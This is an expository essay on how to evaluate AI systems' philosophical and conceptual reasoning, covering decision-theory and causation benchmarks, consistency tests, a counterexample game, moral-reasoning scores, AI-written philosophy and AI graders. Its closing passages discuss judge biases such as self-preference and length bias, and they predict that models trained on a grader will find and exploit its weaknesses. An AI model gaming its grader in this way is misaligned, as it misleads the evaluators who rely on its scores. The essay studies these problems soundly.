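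Attitude scores need more careful interpretation. They record how often a model's answers match evidential decision theory, but some answers also depend on other opinions. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a program it is reviewing will produce an agent that behaves more as causal decision theory prescribes, and the model must decide whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no in all four runs, which counts as the causal answer. But someone who favours evidential decision theory might also think that no warning is necessary. The questions also can't show whether a model prefers evidential decision theory or functional decision theory, under which agents should choose as if they were setting the output of every copy of their own decision procedure. The two theories agree on nearly all of the questions.

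Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory, a trend that Oesterheld and colleagues found earlier. Using this trend to decide which answers are correct would be a mistake, because models may have learned evidential and causal decision theory, and a preference between them, from the same writers, and philosophers who understand both theories well still disagree about which is right.

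### What a score of 98% can still tell

By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was answering 98% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, which leaves about eight mistakes. That is about 97 points on the index's scale, where guessing scores 0 ((98 − 40)/(100 − 40)). A rival that answered 97% of the questions correctly would have made only four more mistakes. That difference could easily be due to chance, so DTBench can no longer rank the leading models.

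The test can still show whether a small model understands the subject, or whether new training has damaged a model that used to do well. It also helps explain results on other tests. If Fable 5 misjudges a critique of causal decision theory, the cause is probably not an error about what the theory recommends. An attitude score is also more informative when the capability score is high, because a model that takes one box but scores 45% on capability questions may not have understood the problem.

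### When the key itself is contested

Questions about causation look just as checkable. Philosophers often study causation with neuron diagrams, in which each neuron fires or stays silent depending on the signals it gets from earlier ones. In the best-known diagram, neurons A and C both fire. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would have made B fire, and B would have made E fire, but C stops B from firing.

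Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, described 25 neuron diagrams in words and asked models whether the last neuron fires and what causes the result. Anyone can work out whether it fires by following the rules, but identifying the cause is harder. In one diagram, neuron C sets off D, which sets off the last neuron, E. Intuitively, C caused E to fire. But if C had not fired, A would have set off B and E would have fired anyway, so C fails the simple test of whether the effect would have happened without it.

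| Model | Fully correct causes | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

All of these models are far behind today's. GPT-4's result isn't directly comparable with the others, because the three newer models had to answer briefly and name only the earliest causes.

The answer key combines several standards. For diagrams that the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall discuss in their 2013 book on causation, the key uses the answer that Paul and Hall consider intuitive. Vervoort and Nikolaev used their own judgment for the other diagrams. They also devised a definition of cause that gives the same answers throughout. Roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, provided that any other route that was blocked stays blocked. In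 the diagram above, if C were silent and B stayed blocked, E would be silent, so C counts as a cause.

That definition can't independently confirm the key, because Vervoort and Nikolaev found it by testing candidates on the same diagrams. They also take a side in an ongoing dispute about whether a cause of a cause is always a cause. Suppose a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life. If the principle holds, the boulder's fall caused her survival. One of the diagrams has this structure, and the key doesn't count the equivalent of the boulder's fall as a cause, so a philosopher who accepts the principle would lose the mark.

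For another diagram, Paul and Hall give no final verdict, and the new definition would need a small change to count C as a cause. Vervoort and Nikolaev write that GPT-4 "correctly identified" C as a cause, although there was no established answer for it to match. If test builders settle doubtful cases by looking at what a strong model chose, they are grading that model partly against its own answers.

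Separate scores would solve part of the problem. For all but two diagrams, GPT-4 correctly said whether the last neuron fires, and that result doesn't depend on any theory of causation. Its score for naming causes, however, measures both skill and agreement with one school of thought.

### Checking whether answers fit together

An evaluator can sometimes find a mistake without an answer key. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Under causal decision theory, defecting is the rational choice at every level of similarity, while under evidential decision theory the case for cooperating gets stronger as similarity rises.

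Six of the models always defected when the similarity was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten runs at 80% similarity but in none at higher levels. Neither theory supports that pattern, so we can call it a mistake without deciding which theory is correct.

ACCoRD applies this idea to conceptual questions in general. It consists of constraints, each a set of linked questions with a logical rule that the answers must satisfy. Each answer is a probability or a ranking of preferences. Language models wrote close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated process filtered them. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567 by hand, about 4% of those written, and only these count towards the index. Checking is necessary because a badly worded constraint can penalise a sensible answer. For example,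 if one question is about "AI systems" and the linked one is about "some AI system", the second claim may reasonably be more probable.

Take again the claims that a certain language model is conscious (A) and that it can suffer (B). One copy of the system under test says that A has a probability of 0.3. Another copy, which can't see that answer and adjust to it, gives "A and B" a probability of 0.4. This breaks the rule

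P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

because A is true in every case in which A and B are both true.

This matters because someone could place a set of bets on which the system is certain to lose money. Suppose the system will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price set by its stated probability for that claim. Someone buys a ticket on A from it for $0.30 and sells it a ticket on "A and B" for $0.40, which leaves them $0.10 ahead. If A and B are both true, the two $1 payments cancel out. If only A is true, the system pays another $1. If A is false, neither ticket pays. The system loses at least $0.10 in every case.

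The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. The right figures might be 0.5 and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, or some other pair. But any acceptable pair has to obey the rule, so even someone with no opinion about machine consciousness can conclude that the two answers are off by at least 0.10 in total, and that at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more.

In August 2026 even the best models scored well below ACCoRD's maximum of 100, which represents perfect consistency. Cooper and colleagues said they were very uncertain about when models would get close to it. *LogiConBench*, a newer test of logical consistency, reports that leading models already exceed 95% accuracy on older tests of this kind, so the difficulty doesn't come from elementary logic alone.

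*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports results for two systems on simpler material, 160 items that each had three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. The researchers asked for the probability that a label was right and the probability that it was not, which should add up to 1. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sums were off by 0.064 on average. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, they were off by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.293 when the researchers calculated the probabilities from how likely its answer was to begin with "yes" or "no". With the second method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

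A consistency score therefore depends partly on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. It also includes random variation, because a system may answer the same question differently when asked again. An evaluator who doesn't measure this variation could mistake it for confused thinking. Li and colleagues repeated their questions to Jev and found that its contradictions were about five times as large as random variation would produce.

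### Using one concept in two tasks

Someone who understands a concept should be able to produce examples of it and recognise them. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested this in ten models with 491 concepts. Each model produced something meant to have a given property and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they gave an example of a concept and then judged it. They averaged 0.40 when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. Gemini 2.5, for example, listed attributes of the six-yard line in a soccer stadium, including that it was clearly marked and strategically important, and then denied that the line had all of them.

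*PotARCin* (2026) reports a similar comparison on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The rule that Claude Opus 4.6 stated matched its own sorting of new examples in 88% of cases, but matched the grids it generated under a constraint in 75%. On a second set of puzzles, the figures were 67% and 55%. Sorting is easier to get right because each answer is a yes or no. When there was a mismatch, the model may have applied a good rule badly, or it may have stated the rule wrongly but solved the puzzle using a better understanding that it didn't put into words.

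More consistent models were not more reliable in medicine. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency with how often the models repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in clinical cases. After adjusting for medical knowledge, a model that scored 0.2 higher on consistency had about 25% greater odds of repeating a mistake. This is weak evidence of a general rule because the study covered only ten models and, within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it.

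High consistency scores may also be linked to medical mistakes simply because some models approve of nearly everything. These tests usually count a model as consistent if it approves of its own work, so such a model would score high and would also be likely to accept incomplete answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that researchers still need to separate this tendency from real consistency. The link was strongest in a test where models judged their own incomplete reasoning, which fits this explanation.

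### How a consistent system can be wrong

A system can satisfy every consistency constraint and still be wrong about every basic question. Suppose a well-informed system gives A a probability of 0.9, B a probability of 0.8, and "A and B" a probability of 0.75, so it must give "neither A nor B" a probability of 0.05. A second system with every basic belief reversed would give A 0.1, B 0.2, and "A and B" 0.05. Both sets of figures obey the laws of probability, so no test of consistency can distinguish the two systems.

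Some consistency tests are also easy to pass. A system that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies P(A) ≥ P(A and B), and its probabilities for a claim and its negation always add up to 1. But it violates the constraint that the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" add up to the probability of A, because its answers add up to 1 instead of 0.5. This is a good reason to use many types of constraint, as ACCoRD does. Even a full set, though, would not catch a system whose answers are coherent but wrong.

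Passing a consistency check is some evidence of competence, but failing one is usually stronger evidence against it. If good reasoners satisfy 95% of constraints and poor reasoners satisfy 60%, a good reasoner is about 1.6 times as likely to satisfy a given constraint (0.95/0.60), while a poor reasoner is eight times as likely to break it (0.40/0.05). Satisfying many constraints would be stronger evidence of competence, unless the system could do so without reasoning well.

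In philosophy, an inconsistency can also be a sign of good judgment. A student who defines knowledge as justified true belief, and then denies that the person in a Gettier case has knowledge, has contradicted himself. Most philosophers think the verdict is right and concluded from the contradiction that the definition is wrong. Students could restore consistency by improving the definition or by giving up the verdict. Both changes would score equally on a consistency test, so an evaluator has to look at the students' arguments for them to judge who reasons better.

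## Testing AI on philosophy it writes itself

None of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index requires a system to write an argument, and a system that judges arguments well may still write bad ones. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, check counterexamples that other copies of the model had written. It accepted only 36% of them, so either the model wrote many bad counterexamples or it rejected many good ones.

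### Passing for a philosopher

Early tests of AI-written philosophy measured whether readers could tell it from a philosopher's work. Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and colleagues further trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on most of the writings of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, and collected one answer to each from Dennett and four from the model. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected about 80%.

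The experts did much better than chance at telling the model's answers from Dennett's, so AI Data & Analytics Network's *AI Impersonates Philosopher in New Study* was wrong to report that the two were indistinguishable. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of language models in research, more accurately says that experts could tell the texts apart, but less reliably than expected.

Even a perfect imitation would have been weak evidence of philosophical skill. The model had learned from Dennett's own books, so it could repeat his opinions in his style without being able to defend them against a new objection. GPT-3 misled expert readers of Dennett about half the time, though even its successor did worse than most people who take the LSAT. A philosopher who reasoned better than Dennett but disagreed with him about consciousness would also fail the test, because readers could easily tell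 their answers from his.

Later researchers asked which text people preferred. A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral problems in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

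A company can learn something from this preference about how the public will receive its product, but much less about how well the product reasons. Readers may prefer advice because it sounds sympathetic or thorough, and they can call a conclusion correct because they already believed it. Appiah was also writing for a newspaper, so his columns had to be interesting as well as right. The crowd workers in the IBM studies barely agreed about which short arguments were good, so a small average preference among the public could have many causes.

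Philosophers' preferences are better informed, but they can conflict with what philosophers say about AI. Justin Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The participants rated philosophical answers without knowing who or what had written them, and gave interviews about AI's place in philosophy. In the interviews, they moved from resistance to accepting AI as a tool, and then to denying on principle that it does philosophy. Yet when rating answers blind, they credited AI answers with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers.

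Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, suggests that some of this may be participants defensively changing their standards. The researchers prefer to say that the study led participants to think harder about what philosophy is. The two sets of judgments don't strictly conflict, since someone can find a text original and still deny that its producer understood it. But the study is a good reason to hide the source of a text from graders, because people with firm views about AI may apply them to the text. Even with the source hidden, graders can misjudge originality, because an answer can seem original to a reader who doesn't know the article the idea came from.

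### The Counterexample Game

A better test checks whether each move in an argument works. Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. Socrates plays a version in Plato's *Republic*. When Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes, Socrates asks about returning a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad.

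Drucker, a philosopher, and Mahowald, a linguist, had language models play this game with 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". In every round, one copy of a model had to describe a realistic case that the current definition would misclassify. Another copy then revised the definition, under instructions not to switch to a different concept, trivialise the definition or merely list exceptions.

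In one version of the experiment, Opus 4.5 played both parts in six ten-round games for each concept, or 1,200 rounds in all. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random in 50-round games, which totaled 6,000 rounds.

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus games. A counterexample was valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case. It was invalid if the definition handled the case correctly, or if the case was confusing, unrealistic or beside the point. Opus judged the same 60 counterexamples.

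The five people accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, and Opus accepted 60%. The people disagreed with Opus in 108 of their 300 judgments, and in 96 of those they rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. Opus's rejections were much more informative than its acceptances, because people agreed with 90% of the rejections (108/120) but only 47% of the acceptances (84/180).

The people also disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, with kappas of 0.10 to 0.38. Kappas between Opus and individual people were no lower, at 0.23 to 0.46, and the kappa between Opus and the human majority was 0.42. If we treat the average kappa between two people, about 0.27, as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.65 for the panel of five, so the panel's verdict on any single counterexample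 is still fairly uncertain.

Some counterexamples were easy to judge. The first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun", and one counterexample described a stressed professional poker player who wasn't enjoying the game. All five people and Opus accepted it, because poker is still a game when a player is miserable. Everyone rejected a counterexample to the idea that neighbours live in close proximity. It described a rural family whose nearest neighbour was two miles away, but in the countryside two miles can count as close.

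A later counterexample in the chain for "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. The counterexample works only if such make-believe is a game. Four of the five people said it isn't, and the fifth found it plausible to call it one. Opus accepted the counterexample on the grounds that make-believe counts as playing a game in developmental psychology, game theory and ordinary usage.

Part of that reasoning is bad. Game theory is the mathematics of strategic choice, and its specialists have no particular authority on what children are doing when they pretend to be pirates. The appeal to ordinary usage is more respectable, since people do talk about games of make-believe. Wittgenstein chose "game" as an example of a word whose uses may have no single feature in common. The majority of four may be right, but the case shows that a model can support a defensible verdict with an irrelevant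 authority, a flaw that a score for the verdict alone would not reflect.

The most useful human response came from a case that split the five raters. The definition of "accuse" was to say someone did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample, presumably because the mother accuses the child without saying that leaving the milk out is wrong. One thought the definition already covered the case. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing which is in fact wrong, or saying both that someone did it and that it was wrong. That distinction is more useful for improving the definition than either verdict, but it appears in the agreement statistics only as disagreement.

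Over 50 rounds, the mixed games went badly. Opus judged the results.

| Mixed-model games | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |
| Average length of definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

A fall in valid counterexamples can mean that the definitions are improving, since a better definition has fewer faults to find and the instructions required a counterexample in every round, whether or not a good one existed. But Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose only modestly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. The definitions kept growing and increasingly resembled lists of special cases, probably because the models were trying to fix faults that didn't exist.

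When Opus played alone, 69% of its first counterexamples were valid, but only 17% to 30% were from the sixth round on. Showing it all the earlier rounds made almost no difference (35% valid with the history and 36% without). Some repairs also undid earlier ones. For example, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, was added to and removed from the definition of "expert" about four times per game.

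Drucker and Mahowald think their figures for valid counterexamples are probably upper bounds, because Opus accepts so many more than people do. That is likely for the early rounds but less certain for the late ones, because people accepted 10% of the counterexamples that Opus rejected, and by the end Opus was rejecting nearly every counterexample. If people had agreed with Opus at the same rates throughout, they would have accepted about 28% of counterexamples at the start of the mixed games and 13% at the end. This estimate is rough because the rates come from early rounds of different games, but it suggests that people's acceptance rate may have fallen less steeply than Opus's.

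The study also has no comparison with pairs of philosophers playing 50 rounds, who might have produced long lists of exceptions too. Philosophers have improved their accounts of causation over decades and had time to abandon an approach and start again, whereas the models had to keep repairing the same definition. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date, even if the method is still current.

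The results bear on a popular hope, which Strohmaier (2026) defends in *AI for Philosophy*, that AI systems could formalise large numbers of published theories and test them against counterexamples. Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, says there are no well-documented cases so far of AI solving a philosophical problem, but thinks systems could make progress by trying far more possibilities than people can. This is most promising in decision theory and other formal subjects, where a computer can check the results. In other subjects, someone has to sort the good counterexamples from the bad. At the rates in Drucker and Mahowald's sample, a typical rater would accept about 320 of 1,000 counterexamples. Filtering them with Opus would leave 600, of which people would accept about 280. A philosopher would then have 400 fewer counterexamples to read, but most of the remaining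 ones would still be bad.

### Scoring the steps of moral reasoning

Most tests of moral reasoning in AI present a dilemma and compare the model's verdict with people's. This rewards agreement and ignores the model's reasons, as does grading against an answer key of philosophers' opinions. Two projects published in July 2026 score the reasoning instead.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) divides moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing their importance, explaining what moral reasons those features give, combining those reasons into a coherent judgment, and recognising when more information is needed. It compares six leading language models with professional philosophers and with people without special training.

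The first experiment used the same kind of short moral scenario that earlier researchers had relied on. The models generally did better than untrained people on several of the five abilities. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that surrounded the relevant details with irrelevant ones. Several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant details in these scenarios.

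For example, a typical scenario might state that a nurse has promised to keep a patient's secret and that the secret puts someone else in danger. Nearly every word is about the conflict. If the same two facts appear on a page about shift patterns, a broken printer and a dispute over parking, the reader has to notice them before weighing them. Real problems are usually more like the second version. Results on short, tidy examples are therefore poor evidence of whether a model can find the weak point in a long safety case. The reversal affected several of the six models but not all of them, so developers may be able to fix it.

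Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested whether models can recover the structure of published arguments. They used a language model to extract arguments, as lists of premises with a conclusion, from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, the three classical families of moral theory. Experts reviewed these arguments and removed about a third for faults such as premises that didn't support the conclusion. The models under test were then shown either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and had to supply the missing part.

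An AI grader matched their answers to the key and calculated F1, a score that combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the key that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models, given the relevant passage, scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and all did worse at finding conclusions than at finding premises. The low scores may partly reflect the scoring method, because the prompt asked for all the conclusions that the premises supported, while the key usually contained one. If a model lists four conclusions and one of them exactly matches the only conclusion in the key, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.25, and its F1 is only 0.40.

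Kierans and colleagues suspected this kind of problem after reading Opus 4.5's written reasoning. The model lost marks for listing too many conclusions, for stating a conclusion more generally than the answer key did, and for splitting a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves, which the grader would not match to the whole claim. The researchers found no sign that the model was refusing to engage with uncomfortable arguments.

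When the researchers then told four newer models how many premises to find, scores on those questions rose by 0.14 to 0.18, with Opus 4.5 going from 0.51 to 0.66. Asking for a single conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20. Giving all five models in the follow-up the same improved instructions raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 led the rest by about 0.09, almost entirely because it was better at finding conclusions. Much of the original result therefore came from a misunderstanding about the form of the answer.

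Another follow-up removed the source passage from conclusion questions, which did little harm to the models' performance and often improved it. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models knew these well-known arguments from training. Some of the conclusions may also have been easy to work out. In one published example, the premises are that if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the experience machine, and that refusing it isn't irrational. It follows by simple logic that pleasure isn't the only thing that matters. To tell memory from inference, the researchers would need arguments that no model has read.

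The benchmark has no human score for comparison, and the grader agreed only moderately with the one person who checked it (a kappa of 0.52). The researchers also chose the grader based on how well it graded answers from two other models, so it may have been less fair to the way the tested models phrased their answers. The benchmark's most useful lesson is that evaluators who see a low score for reasoning should read some of the answers before believing it.

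### An article written mostly by Claude

Journals test complete arguments by standards that philosophers already use. In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares the collaboration to that between a heavy-handed supervisor and a doctoral student. The journal listed him as the only author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgments.

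The article shows that a language model can write most of a paper that a respected journal will print. It doesn't show that the model could have done so alone, because Goldstein contributed the things that are hardest to test, including choosing a thesis worth defending and finding mistakes. A full record of the drafts and corrections would be more informative than the published version. The article would be evidence of something closer to independent skill if Goldstein corrected only a few references than if he had to remove a fallacy from every section, in which case it would be evidence of good editing.

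A single acceptance is also a noisy measurement. Referees' recommendations agree only slightly more often than chance, and the editors had a reason to publish besides the article's quality, since they hoped to start a debate about AI in research, according to Linacre (2026) in *Philosophically speaking*. The number of failed attempts matters too, but readers rarely learn it. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, by Weinberg (2026), mentions that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. A published article is weaker evidence of skill if it was the best of several hundred submissions than if it was the only one.

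Later that month, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports the reasons given by Seth Lazar, an associate editor who also worked on *Discerning What Matters*. Lazar explained that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to share knowledge but few to identify talent. On this view, a publication is a rough test of a philosopher's skill only if readers can rule out that a model wrote the paper.

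Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran an AI-text detector on 11,954 philosophy papers published since 2021. The share of text it flagged rose after 2022 and reached about 12% in 2026. If the estimate is right, referees regularly approve prose written by AI. But the detector analyzes wording, so its results don't show whether a philosopher used a model to tidy the English or to produce the argument.

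### The AI Philosophy Competition

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, philosophers at the National University of Singapore, have organised a more public test, the AI Philosophy Competition. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026. The essays had to be mainly AI-generated, with some human guidance allowed, and each needed a report explaining how the entrant produced it. A committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce the results at the end of January 2027. The three main prizes are worth $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can award another $5,000 for creative methods. Weinberg lists the competition among current efforts to assess AI as an author of philosophy, along with a study of AI's philosophical skills that Daily Nous reported on September 25, 2026.

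This design improves on a single journal article because several experts will read essays made in different ways, and the reports should show how much people contributed. The judges can also reward a good essay on a subject that no test builder thought of, which a benchmark with a fixed set of questions cannot do.

The winner will still be the best of an unknown number of attempts. Suppose a system writes an excellent essay once in every 100 tries. Someone who generates 300 essays has a 95% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and can submit it if they recognise it. The judges would see an excellent essay from a system that nearly always fails, and the entrant might have been the one who recognised that it was excellent. The reports will help with this only if they include the number of essays the entrants threw away.

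Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) raises a different concern, that the judges lean towards fairly technical areas, where language models might do better. Strohmaier's view that formal subjects are the most promising gives this some support. Greaves and some of the other judges work on ethics, but often with formal methods. A brilliant winning essay in decision theory would therefore be weak evidence that AI can write well about friendship or political obligation.

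The rules also require every entry to have a human custodian, who supplies a name and email address but needn't have contributed to the philosophy. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) reproduces messages from an AI agent called Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but had no custodian. According to the messages, the contest can reveal only what an AI does when a human vouches for it. Weinberg finds the complaint hard to follow and admits that it may be a hoax. The requirement may be another filter on which essays reach the judges, even if custodians only fill in a form, because people probably won't put their names on essays they think are bad.

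The published rules don't provide for human essays among the entries. The judges will know that AI wrote most of what they are reading, and the study of 16 scholars suggests that this could raise or lower their opinion of it. Goodsell and Thornley could learn more by adding some unpublished essays by doctoral students, putting all the essays in the same format, and having the judges grade them before learning which ones AI wrote. They could also publish each judge's grades separately. If the judges agreed with each other no more than journal referees do, the order of the top three would mean little, but a large gap between the average grades for the students' essays and the AI essays would still be informative.

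## Letting AI do the grading

An expert needs 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short position. At 10 minutes each, rating every critique in LMCA once takes about 240 hours. Training a model to argue better requires far more ratings than that, so test builders use AI graders.

### Setting up a grader and checking it

The simplest AI grader is a language model with a rubric. When Dhoot and colleagues used LMCA, they showed each model a position, a critique and a shortened rubric, told it to think step by step, and asked for the seven scores in a fixed format. Small choices, such as the limit on answer length, can spoil the results. The researchers first allowed 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer, but one model usually ran out before it finished reasoning, so they had to run it again with four times the limit.

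Cooper and colleagues also give the grader rated examples. If a position already has three critiques with expert ratings, the grader reads all three before scoring a fourth written by another model. The examples show what a 0.3 or a 0.9 looks like for that position. Cooper and colleagues describe the grades as fairly accurate and hope to use this method to add an argument-writing test to their index.

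The rating a model gives can change from one run to the next, so evaluators often average several runs. Averaging reduces random variation, as adding people to a panel does, but it doesn't remove mistakes the model makes every time.

Evaluators can check an AI grader against expert ratings, as LMCA does, but one overall figure isn't enough. A grader might do well on average and still overrate arguments written by language models, which make up most of what it will have to grade.

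### A judge trained on expert ratings

In August 2026, researchers working with LMCA reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* that a few hundred expert ratings could make a model a much better grader. They chose Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized model they could retrain themselves. They asked it for one digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first, and averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for 6, 0.3 for 7 and 0.2 for 8 would give a rating of 6.7. This method gives the same rating every time. It also suits training, because LMCA contains many scores but few written explanations for a model to learn from.

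Reasoning reduced Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.108 to 0.100. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, improved more, from 0.065 to 0.050. Reasoning may therefore be more helpful to strong models in judging critiques than the 2025 results suggested, although this was a small evaluation.

During training, the researchers rewarded the model for putting probability on the expert's rating and, to a lesser extent, on nearby digits, since an expert who gave 0.6 could easily have given 0.7. They repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data into training and test sets. The trained model had a lower ranking error than the original on all five test sets and closed about half of the gap to Opus.

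Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. One test set contained 100 that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Bad critiques | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before | Rated 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages before training represent about 17 and 4 critiques, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The untrained model may have treated fluent, confident prose as good argument. But LMCA includes some of its model-written critiques because AI judges overrated them, which could produce the same pattern.

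The ranking error is better evidence than the drop to zero. A model that had only learned to give lower scores would also stop awarding 0.9, but lowering every score equally wouldn't change the order of the critiques.

The researchers then checked whether the model had only learned to recognise a style. They tested it on rewritten critiques, where it kept its advantage over the original model, and on Mandarin translations, where it did worse than the original model on two of the five test sets. They may have stopped training too early, because the ranking error fell a great deal in both languages on the one split of the data where they trained for longer.

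| Ranking error | Before training | After 3 passes through the data | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

These checks make it unlikely that the model relies on particular phrases, but they don't show that it follows the arguments. Suppose weak critiques in LMCA tend to list several objections, while strong ones develop a single objection. A model could then learn to rate critiques by counting objections, and translating a critique into Mandarin wouldn't change the count. The untrained model also gave rewritten critiques nearly the same ratings as the originals, even though it badly overrated weak ones.

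A harder check would keep most of the wording but break the argument. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument come close to such a check, since they open with the same sentence. Even a model that passed might have learned one person's standards, because Emery Cooper gave most of LMCA's ratings.

### Length, style and authorship

Most evidence about the biases of AI graders comes from writing other than philosophy. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of the same articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. A longer summary may contain more of what matters, so this isn't necessarily a bias.

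*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality with two tests. The judge compares an answer with a version padded with filler, then compares a complete answer with a shortened one. A judge that responds only to length will choose the longer text both times, while a good judge will choose the complete answer but not the padded one. Three of the judges preferred the padded version and Claude slightly preferred the unpadded one, but all four recognised complete answers. An evaluator could run the same tests on critiques by adding sentences that contribute nothing to the objection.

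AI graders can also show source attribution bias, which *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses. A model with this bias finds the same argument more or less credible depending on where it supposedly came from. Hiding the source should prevent most of this, as with human graders.

An AI grader might unfairly favour its own arguments when comparing them with a rival's. *UDA* (2025) reports that on one benchmark some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90%, relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by as much as 38%.

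*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the apparent favouritism is just uncertainty. A model that answered a question badly may be unable to tell which of two answers is better, so it will sometimes choose its own bad answer by chance. The researchers therefore measured how much more likely a model is to choose its own bad answer than another model's equally bad answer to the same question. On a set of open-ended requests, a small Qwen model gave its own worse answer an average probability of 37.6% of being the better one, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' equally bad answers.

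When the researchers applied this correction to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, and on the open-ended requests it was larger in bigger Qwen models, at 9.2 points with 14 billion parameters and 11.9 with 32 billion. These models are old and small by current standards, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that stronger graders are fairer. A similar test on arguments could use LMCA's expert ratings to find equally weak critiques by different models.

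### When models train on the grades

The researchers who trained the Qwen judge see it as a step towards training other models to write arguments that such a judge rates highly. They expect those models to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses.

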